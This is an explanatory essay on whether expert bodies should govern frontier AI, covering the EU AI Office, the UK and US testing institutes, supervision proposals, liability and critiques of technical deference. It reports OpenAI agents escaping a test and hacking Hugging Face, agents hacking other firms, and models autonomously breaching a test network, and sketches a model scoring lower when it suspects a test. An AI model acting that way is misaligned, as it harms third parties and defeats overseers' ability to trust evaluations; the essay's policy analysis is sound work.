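# Should expert-led, top-down institutions be trusted to govern frontier AI?

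## What would it mean for experts to govern frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies at the frontier in late 2026. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan a chemistry experiment, whereas older AI systems typically did one job, such as reading X-rays. The same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and a model acting on its own might do damage nobody asked for. Many proposals would therefore place frontier AI under a central body of technical experts. Opponents doubt that the experts know enough, that they would stay independent, or that they have any right to decide for everyone else.

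Since the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers need a fixed test for which models count. The closest category in the European Union's AI Act is the general-purpose model "with systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide to one part of the Act, the law presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model that it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact. The category matches "frontier" only loosely, because the threshold stays the same while computing gets cheaper, so models well behind the leaders will cross it in time.

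### Expert-led and top-down

An expert-led body bases its decisions or advice mainly on the judgement of people chosen for their specialist knowledge. In top-down governance, a central authority sets rules or makes decisions that bind those below it. People who argue about "technocracy" tend to have both in mind, but either can occur without the other.

The EU's scientific panel on AI is expert-led but cannot give orders. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to the press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers, must publish a declaration of interests, and may not take instructions from anyone. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, a simple majority of them can send a "qualified alert", with facts and reasons, to the AI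 Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then use its powers to look into the matter, but it does not have to. The panel also cannot demand a company's documents. A third of the members can ask the Commission to request them, but the AI Office can refuse.

An example of the reverse case is an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which needed no specialist's agreement. It replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch of the US government. The US Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page cites the technology's "limitless promise" as a reason and adds that the department is updating its communications as directed. The order applied even to the government's own AI testers,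 whose centre now has "Super Intelligence" in its name.

A body can employ experts without being expert-led. For example, a ministry may have a hundred machine-learning researchers on staff while the minister decides on grounds other than their advice.

### A ladder of powers

Expert bodies also differ in how much power they have. Their possible powers, from weakest to strongest, are informing, testing, setting standards, supervising, and licensing or stopping a model.

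A body that informs gathers and reports evidence. The evidence can change what ministers, companies and voters believe, but they remain free to ignore it.

The body's staff produce new evidence by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. They need access to the model, preferably before its release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), developers often hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure the model's underlying ability.

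Setting standards means writing down which tests a company should run, which results should worry it, and how it should protect the model from theft. Companies may follow a standard by choice or because a law requires it. Car safety is a familiar example. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) describes how government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data, and use it to set national standards.

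Supervision is continuous oversight of a company by officials with access to its staff, records and systems, as in banking. Supervisors can examine a model as an evaluator would, but they can also read the company's security logs and talk to an engineer who opposed a launch.

The strongest powers a body can have are to license models and to order them stopped. Under licensing, a company needs the body's approval before it trains or releases a model, so the burden of proof is on the company. To issue a stop order, the body must find grounds for acting against a model that already exists. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes licences for large training runs and a board that could order shutdowns, with the scientists in a separate advisory group.

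A body's rung does not determine whether a company can refuse it. Two institutes might run the same evaluation on the same model, one because the company agreed and the other because the law required it. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) lists centralisation and strength of enforcement as separate dimensions. The British and American institutes, for example, are each a single national body, but neither can oblige a company to do anything.

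### Where existing bodies stand

Two international efforts let experts inform policy but give them no legal right to access a company's models or records. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and governments nominate an advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how developers might manage them, but makes no policy recommendations. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

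The EU's scientific panel also mostly provides information, but the Commission can appoint its members to evaluate models. Its alerts carry more weight than an ordinary report because the AI Act lists them as a reason for the AI Office to investigate a model.

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute, a testing body, in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The science department announced the present name on 14 February 2025 (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, 2025). The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes its work as covering research on advanced AI, model evaluation and international coordination. The institute has no statute of its own and tests models by agreement with their developers. A public petition, in Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory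 body*, calls for it to have the legal authority it lacks to evaluate models before release and block dangerous ones.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute. Since the September order it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, put it on the testing rung, with some work on standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for abilities relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also has the duty, unusual for a neutral tester, of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary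 regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reports that companies still grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Its three authors include former AI chiefs of NIST and the National Security Agency. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre's budget is also small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's by the figures in ABC News.

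Of the institutions considered here, the EU AI Office has the most authority. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, but until 2 August 2026 the Office could only engage with them informally. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity that the Office gained on that date.

- **Documents.** The Office can require technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance records.
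- **Evaluation.** Where the documents are insufficient, or where it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* extends this access to source code. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.
- **Measures.** Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can call on a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has exposed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

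Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

Under these powers, a company must tell the Commission that it is developing one of the most advanced models, but it does not need a license to release it. Supervision is also weaker than in banking, because officials must make a reasoned request for access and have no permanent presence inside the company. The Office's scientists can make the case for the most severe measures, such as a recall, but the Commission, whose members are politicians, makes the decision.

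How the powers work in practice is still unclear. The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. It may now face such a case. In October 2026 the Office was making inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers that conduct. Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Staffing is also a constraint. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators smaller still, and cites a recommendation by the group Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160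 people on this work by 2030.

### The rival approaches

A central expert body is one option among several, and a country can combine it with others.

- Liability law makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to take care without any official approving their models.
- Existing sector agencies can each police AI in their own field, such as medicine or finance, an approach that Schiff identifies as the prevailing American one.
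- Competing private overseers would check companies under public accreditation of the kind that the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes.
- Company self-governance relies on developers' own promises, as in the industry accord that the White House announced in September, which Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, covered.
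- Public deliberation would have citizens, for instance in assemblies chosen by lot, weigh which risks are worth taking.

### Three questions that get mixed up

Suppose an expert body announces that a new model is safe to release, and someone objects. The objector may think that the tests missed a problem, that officials kept quiet about a problem the tests found, or that the officials were competent and honest but had no right to decide how much danger other people should live with. These objections concern knowledge, conduct and authority, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

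Whether experts know enough can be judged by their track records and methods. One measure is calibration, or how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. Another is how often they approve something dangerous (a wrong clearance) or stop something safe (a wrong block). The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" because models outgrow the tests, results come without stated margins of error, and a certificate for one version may not hold for the next.

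Whether experts would act on what they know depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them and where they hope to work next. The usual worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the industry it oversees, but politicians can also put pressure on a regulator. A body can also keep its skills but stop being useful to outsiders. In 2026 the US centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing, and by August members of Congress were asking why, ABC News reported. This doesn't show that the testing got worse, but the public could no longer learn from it.

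Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, which is different from the ability to make good ones. Even if every specialist agreed that a model had a 1% chance of helping someone cause a disaster and would also speed up medical research, their agreement would not settle whether to accept the risk for the benefit. Legitimacy also depends on what a governing body chooses to examine. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

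Much of the disagreement over expert government of AI comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. For example, understanding the technology best doesn't by itself give experts the right to decide, and an elected minister may have every right to decide without knowing what an evaluation means. Similarly, taking the industry's money is a matter of conduct and doesn't prove that experts' findings are wrong, since a paid evaluator's result may be accurate.

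How much the questions of knowledge, conduct and right matter depends on a body's rung on the ladder. Knowledge matters most for a body that only informs, because outsiders can compare its report with other evidence and critics can respond to a bad report by publishing a better one. Conduct matters more once a body has private access to models and chooses what to disclose. Once it can order a recall, the question of its right to do so can't be avoided. Warranted trust means relying on a body in proportion to good evidence that it is competent, honest and correctable. Such trust is therefore harder to earn near the top of the ladder, where a mistaken order stays in force until someone with the authority reverses it.

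## Why might frontier AI need a specialist body?

Supporters of a specialist body disagree about how much power it should have, but most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. Frontier AI could do severe harm, and much of that harm would fall on people who neither built the models nor chose to use them.
2. Developers know far more about their models than legislators or judges do.
3. Models change faster than legislatures can pass laws.
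4. Compensation after the event cannot make good some of the harms.
5. So someone with technical skill and access to the models must examine them before release.

The evidence for the four premises is uneven, and even if all of them hold, the conclusion needs some help.

### Severe harm to outsiders

In July 2026 several of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Economists call harm to a bystander like Hugging Face an externality. The company that causes the harm doesn't automatically pay for it, and so has too little reason to prevent it. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the incident in a letter to the UK's AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments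 were enough.

It is harder to say how severe such harms could become. On 29 November the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute's staff believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called this highly uncertain. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That count depends partly on how often victims notice that an attacker used AI.

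Wills, who supports strong oversight, concedes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that many of the risks, especially the most serious, are still speculative. The premise therefore holds for damage on the scale of a serious hack, but whether it holds for a catastrophe is a matter of judgement. That may be enough for the argument, because a government can justify an inspection, which costs little, on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

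### What the developers know

OpenAI sorts its own models by how dangerous they are. In cybersecurity, its highest level, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached this level. The company had written the definition, run the tests and decided what to publish, so outsiders learnt of the risk only because OpenAI told them.

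Governments have had trouble checking such announcements. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 MPs found some developers had not let the UK institute test their models before release, although that testing was meant to be a focus of its work. Developers that do give outsiders access may also limit what the public learns. In the exchange with Burnham, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

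The premise that companies understand frontier AI better than governments do is well supported, but even developers don't fully understand their models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A specialist body with full access would learn what the companies know, but it would have the same gaps in its understanding.

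### Speed

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By December two newer models were breaking into a much harder network in every run they completed. The UK had by then had a testing institute for three years but had not passed a law on frontier AI.

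Some laws, however, go out of date faster than others. A statute that names a quantity of computing power may need revision within a few years. The duty to take reasonable care, by contrast, has applied to steam boilers, cars and aircraft without anyone rewriting it for each. The pace of AI is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but someone still has to say what reasonable care requires of a company training a new model. Judges can decide that after an accident, with the help of expert witnesses, and a specialist body could decide it earlier.

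Specialist bodies can be slow. A US agency normally has to publish a draft of a binding rule, collect comments and then defend the final rule in court. This is a reason to prefer a body that can act on what it learns without making a new rule each time.

### Harm that money cannot repair

Compensation can't bring back people who have died, and a court order can't undo the release of an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, copies will already be on computers that the developer doesn't control.

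Another problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so any precaution that removes the risk for less than that is worth taking. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million. If it considers only its own interests, it will refuse to spend $100 million on a precaution worth $1 billion to society.

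Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, although insurers would have to price a risk with almost no history of claims. The gap is also smaller for a company like Alphabet than for a start-up. Money can repair most of the harm AI does today, such as the damage from a hacked network or the loss from bad financial advice. The premise applies to a minority of cases, though these are the ones supporters of a specialist body care about most.

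### From looking to deciding

If the argument for examining models "before release" works at all, it supports examining them throughout development. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so an official who looked at models only just before they went on sale could have missed it. Companies also use their newest models internally, including to build the next ones.

Many people who use this argument want the specialist body to make the final decision, but the argument only supports having someone skilled inspect the models. A body could test a model, report that it is dangerous and leave the decision to a minister or a court. To justify a power to block, supporters also have to argue that those decision-makers would act too late or wrongly on what the body told them.

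The argument also depends on an examination detecting the danger. Safety tests have serious weaknesses, but they can reveal facts that nobody outside the field could have established.

### What a specialist test can find

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. Its staff had built a simulated computer network called Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, and then had AI models try to break into it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, describes the network as belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it and followed good security practice.

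Zero Energy's builders gave the network stronger defences than the one in the April test and deliberately left no way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, with no human help. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

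The task was easier than a real attack because, as Thesis9 notes, the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore measured what the model can do, which is more than a customer could get the public version to do. The National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience in response to the result (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

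A minister or a judge could not have found this out, because the test took months of skilled work and OpenAI had to provide models without their usual protections. It is good evidence that skill and access together can give a government knowledge it would otherwise lack.

These results are weaker evidence for trusting the specialists' expectations. Faisal reports that the institute had expected the network to hold for some time, but the models beat it on the first try. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards was also already public when the results came out, and the institute could not have delayed the launch.

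### How supervision would work

A test like Zero Energy covers particular models at one time, with the developer's consent. Supervision would make access permanent and compulsory. Wills describes it as combining strong powers to gather information with discretion over how to act on it. The idea is modelled on bank supervision. Bank supervisors can read a bank's internal documents, question staff at any level, look at a new product before launch and demand changes if something worries them.

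In Wills's version for AI, the legislature would first prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then send regular reports on its work, safety measures and test results. If something in the reports looked odd, supervisors could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and read the documentation on what the model can and cannot do.

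Useful evidence would include records of what a model wrote while working on a problem, alerts from the company's own monitoring of its AI agents, and a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Supervisors would not need commercially sensitive information that seldom bears on safety, such as training algorithms.

No supervisor could check all of this directly, because a frontier company has far more staff and data than any regulator. Bank supervisors face the same problem, so they mainly check how a bank manages its own risks. They examine the underlying data themselves when a question is especially important or they doubt what the bank has told them.

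Suppose a developer reports that a new model did worse than its predecessor on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. The supervisors remember the earlier score, find the drop strange and ask for the records. They find that the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. They then rerun the test in a form the model is less likely to recognise, and ask the company to delay the launch until they finish. An official who saw only the new score would have had no reason to be suspicious.

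Supervisors need to know a company well to notice such things. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 staff dedicated to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives inspectors offices at power plants. British bank supervisors mostly work from outside the banks, and AI supervisors could probably work off-site too, except when examining a model too sensitive to leave the company's building. Teams this large are expensive, but only a few companies work at the frontier, and a government could charge them fees to cover the cost.

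At first the supervisors might only pass on good safety practices from one developer to another, which would raise standards at the worst ones. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a launch or require changes to a system, and in an extreme case they could revoke a company's licence. Most of the time, the threat of these measures would be enough to make companies comply. A company can also expect less scrutiny if it answers questions openly than if it conceals things.

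Supervision has two advantages over fixed rules. A company that knows exactly what it must report can arrange its affairs to look good on those items, but it can't easily prepare for questions it doesn't foresee. And officials who spend years with a company learn things that help a government write better rules later. Wills gives this as a reason to start early, so that the state can build up knowledge now and hold off on rigid rules until it has grounds for them.

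The same discretion also creates problems. Wills lists arbitrary decisions, officials who defer to the industry or obstruct useful products, companies that can't tell how to comply, and a store of secrets that would attract hackers. He thinks none of these is reason enough to reject the proposal. This is plausible for the uncertainty about how to comply and the risk of hacking, which a government can reduce with published guidance and good security.

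Deference is a harder problem because supervision makes it worse. Working closely with a company helps officials understand it, but also exposes them to its way of thinking and its job offers. Bank supervisors have a mixed record, but they can at least check a bank against agreed measures, such as how much capital it has. There is no equivalent measure for the safety of an AI model. Flexible oversight suits a field without settled measures, but their absence also makes lenient decisions harder to expose.

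### Two proposals from late 2026

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) calls for Congress to create a new federal agency immediately. He is a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House. The commission would have about five members rather than a single head, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. It might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, with one version for the public and another for officials with security clearance.

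The commission could investigate companies, fine them and require regular reports. It could make rules, generally after weighing costs and benefits, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review the rules and fines, and "probably" the emergency orders. Sunstein would, in principle, like the commission to be independent of the president, but he thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made that unlikely.

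Sunstein leaves open two large questions, whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. Licensing matters a great deal to the five-step argument, because without it a company could release a model before the commission had examined it. The post also sketches a design more than it defends one. Sunstein cites current risks and public concern as the reasons for a commission, but doesn't compare it with the alternatives.

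The British proposal comes from *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons report published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members are Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs. The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it is not a regulator. The institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's.

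The committee identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. Half of them concern what the government can find out:

- it has no legal right of access to models
- nobody independent verifies companies' safety claims
- developers need not produce evidence of safety before release
- they need not report incidents
- whistleblowers have too little protection

Three more gaps concern control. The committee wants tighter limits on training and on companies' internal use of models, including enforceable containment. It also wants powers to restrict or halt deployment and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The remaining gaps are that nobody has defined acceptable harm and that victims have poor means of redress.

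Halting a model would be the most drastic of these powers, and the committee thinks the government, not specialists, must have the final say over what risks society accepts. The government would be accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions. This fits the five-step argument well, since its premises support having experts examine models more strongly than letting them give the orders. It also makes the committee's plan less technocratic than Sunstein's, in which the commission itself would issue the emergency orders.

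The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks no single approach is enough. Alongside targeted regulation, it suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It suggests a convention because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. A British order could keep a model off the British market, but it couldn't stop a company in California from training one.

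Burnham took up some of these ideas on 30 November. According to the transcript that Byrne published, he set out four principles, one of which is that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the laboratories. He offered the principles to start a discussion in the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027.

### The case for existing agencies and courts

Opponents of a new body reply that the law already covers most of the harm AI can do. If an employer discriminates, equality law applies whether or not software chose the candidates. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues along these lines in the American debate, and British ministers have held a similar position. A minister's written answer of January 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists data protection, competition, equality and online safety law as rules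 that already apply to AI, and mentions an earlier promise to strengthen the existing regulators. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* also called regulation by sector the right approach.

A more general version holds that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan discuss this view in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), though they prefer rules that apply to the large developers as companies. Regulating uses makes sense partly because the same model can draft a poem or a fraudulent email, and an official who examines the model cannot know which it will be. A medical regulator also understands what a wrong dose does to a patient, which a machine-learning expert may not. Finally, rules about use spare a developer from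 needing approval for a general tool because of what a few customers might do.

Liability has another advantage that advocates of a specialist body tend to overlook. If developers know far more than the government, it makes sense to give them a reason to use that knowledge. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes will look for dangers that no official has thought of, and the state needs no expertise until a case reaches court.

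Liability may not fall on the right company. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by British MPs and peers, calls the existing law patchy and confused. Many regulators deal with some of the harms of AI, but none coordinates the others. Developers are also too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less powerful and less able to identify the risks. Passing on liability gives developers less reason to act on what they know, and they know the most.

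Parliament could correct that fault without creating a specialist body, by limiting the contracts that shift liability away from developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to go further. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce its decisions. But the harms in the committee's report include biased profiling of prisoners and unfair discipline of workers, which come from particular uses of AI. A prisons inspectorate or an employment tribunal that understood AI could deal with many of these harms.

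The case for relying on existing agencies and courts rather than a specialist body is stronger when harm occurs in a familiar setting, has an identifiable victim and costs an amount that someone can pay. Most of the harm AI does now fits that description. Even the Hugging Face attack partly fits, since the victim and the company responsible are known and the damage can be valued in money. But no sector agency was responsible for monitoring OpenAI's tests before the attack.

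The argument for a specialist body is stronger when a model is dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use. No hospital or bank regulator would have built Zero Energy, and no court could have ordered the test unless a victim had sued. The argument is also stronger when the harm would be too large to compensate, or when a victim could not prove which model an attacker had used.

A country that wants both will have to decide how they interact. Incident reports and test results could help victims prove in court that a developer knew of a danger. But if a developer could use an official clearance as a defence, a wrong clearance would both allow a dangerous model to be released and leave its victims with nobody to sue.

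## What do AI experts know, and where does their expertise stop?

The Zero Energy test showed that two OpenAI models could break into a well-defended network. It could not show how many criminals would use such a model, how quickly hospitals and banks would improve their defences, or whether the model's benefits to everyone else are worth the extra break-ins. The main objection to putting AI experts in charge is that answering these questions takes different skills. Someone can be very good at building or testing models but no better than other educated people at predicting how models will affect society or deciding which effects matter most.

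### What the critics think is missing

Officials who find AI baffling tend to hand AI policy to computer scientists. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) calls this habit technical deference and thinks it leaves governments with blind spots. By his count, only 4 of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee had non-technical backgrounds. Mittelsteadt is a computer scientist himself, and wrote the piece as a fellow of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

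Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress commissioned in 2020 to study a shared national supply of computing power and data for AI researchers. The underlying question was whether the cost of computing keeps everyone except the big companies out of AI research. That is an economic question, but Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report included detailed plans for running the resource but only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt adds that computing costs are usually not a serious barrier. That is open to dispute, since a university can't afford to train a frontier model, and two paragraphs by technical experts could not settle it.

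Tyler Cowen, an economist at the same university, compares AI researchers to public-health officials during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a 2023 Star Tribune column, he wrote that those officials were trained to put safety first, and that this led to long school closures and needless economic damage in America. He feared the same mistake from Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer who had just left Google and was warning about AI. Cowen wanted someone to estimate the harm a pause in AI research would do, including any delay to cures for cancer. He also doubted that computer scientists could say how rival AI systems would keep one another in check. In the Mercatus Center's version of the column, *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI*, he assigns that question to social and political scientists.

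The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, drew a similar complaint in 2023 when it announced it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger cite earlier engineers who understood their machines but not the people using them. Car designers used crash-test dummies built like the average man, and women died in crashes at higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin, often missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned COVID patients.

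Vallor and Luger also ask who decides which harms are "significant" and whose values an AI system should follow. These questions are a separate problem from the engineering failures, although Vallor and Luger treat them as one. Better measurement can correct a crash-test dummy of the wrong size, but it can't show whose values should count.

Other critics focus more on how people behave around a machine. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a 2024 brief by Oduro and Kneese for the research institute Data & Society, cites official investigations of two crashes involving self-driving cars. Both cars had suitable safety features, but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to, so testing the cars alone would not have revealed the cause. Oduro and Kneese want governments to hire people from the humanities and social sciences to study AI in use, and to create some posts that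 require no technical training.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University suggests that new staff would not help much if they kept studying danger as a property of a model. The response to Hurricane Katrina was too narrow in a similar way. The authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences because the levees had broken, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay recommends that governments start from a harm and work backwards through everything that affects it. For fake sexual images, that includes the model, the datasets, the search engines, the payment companies and the groups that help victims get pictures taken down.

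These critics agree that AI experts have too much influence, but they want different changes. Mittelsteadt would change who leads, Oduro and Kneese would change who is on the staff, and the Knight Institute would move much of the work away from models. Their politics differ too. Cowen expects a fuller analysis to favour letting AI development continue, while Oduro and Kneese expect it to reveal discrimination that governments should stop.

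The Knight Institute's criticism is the most damaging to existing bodies, because the British and American institutes were set up mainly to test models. But it applies better to some harms than to others. A chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager depends on months of conversation and the people around them, whereas a model that can break into almost any network is dangerous in nearly every setting. Even by the essay's account, model tests are necessary, though not sufficient.

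### Doing the work and talking about it

A regulator can't employ a leading practitioner of every field it deals with. *Third Wave of Science Studies*, a 2002 paper by the sociologists Collins and Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough skill to add something to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a serious conversation with the people who can. A good supervisor of AI companies needs at least interactional expertise, but not necessarily the contributory expertise of an engineer who trains models.

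Harry Collins had acquired this expertise by spending years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced background noise to the level LIGO needed, and that building the same thing 4 kilometres long would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins questioned this argument, which sounds conclusive to anyone who has only read about the subject. He asked whether the prototype had run in the same configuration as the planned detector, which it had not, and whether the new configuration could bring new noise. "Of course," said Barish, though he expected only the dull kind that hard work would remove.

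Collins did not win the argument, and he thinks the decision rightly stayed with Barish, who had to answer for it. But a supervisor should be able to ask questions like his. Suppose a developer reports that a model failed a test of hacking ability. A supervisor with interactional expertise would ask whether the tested version had the same tools and time to work on the problem as the version customers will get.

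This ability is hard to acquire. Collins passed as a physicist in a written question-and-answer test after nearly ten years of immersion, and the organisers had banned mathematical questions. Collins and Evans suggest a simpler check of whether a person knows what specialists think of the papers in their field. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his earlier claims of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Other physicists ignored it, but nobody could have learned that from the journal. An official who knows AI only from published papers would similarly be unable to tell which safety results researchers take seriously. It is also hard for outsiders to recognise real experts.

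Regulators can lack the expertise to judge a technology themselves. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of the computer system that managed flights on Boeing's 747-400. Staff at the US aviation regulator did not know the system well enough to say how to test it or to check that it met the rules. The branches in charge of advanced computer systems left an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans to the manufacturer's own engineers. Downer concludes that because the regulator could not judge the aircraft, it was judging whether it could trust the engineers.

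The UK's AI Security Institute is better placed in one respect, because its staff design and run difficult tests and so have contributory expertise in testing. This doesn't mean that they could train a frontier model, or that they know how it will affect wages. Collins and Evans hold that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism, so a machine-learning researcher's opinion on wages has no more authority than any other citizen's.

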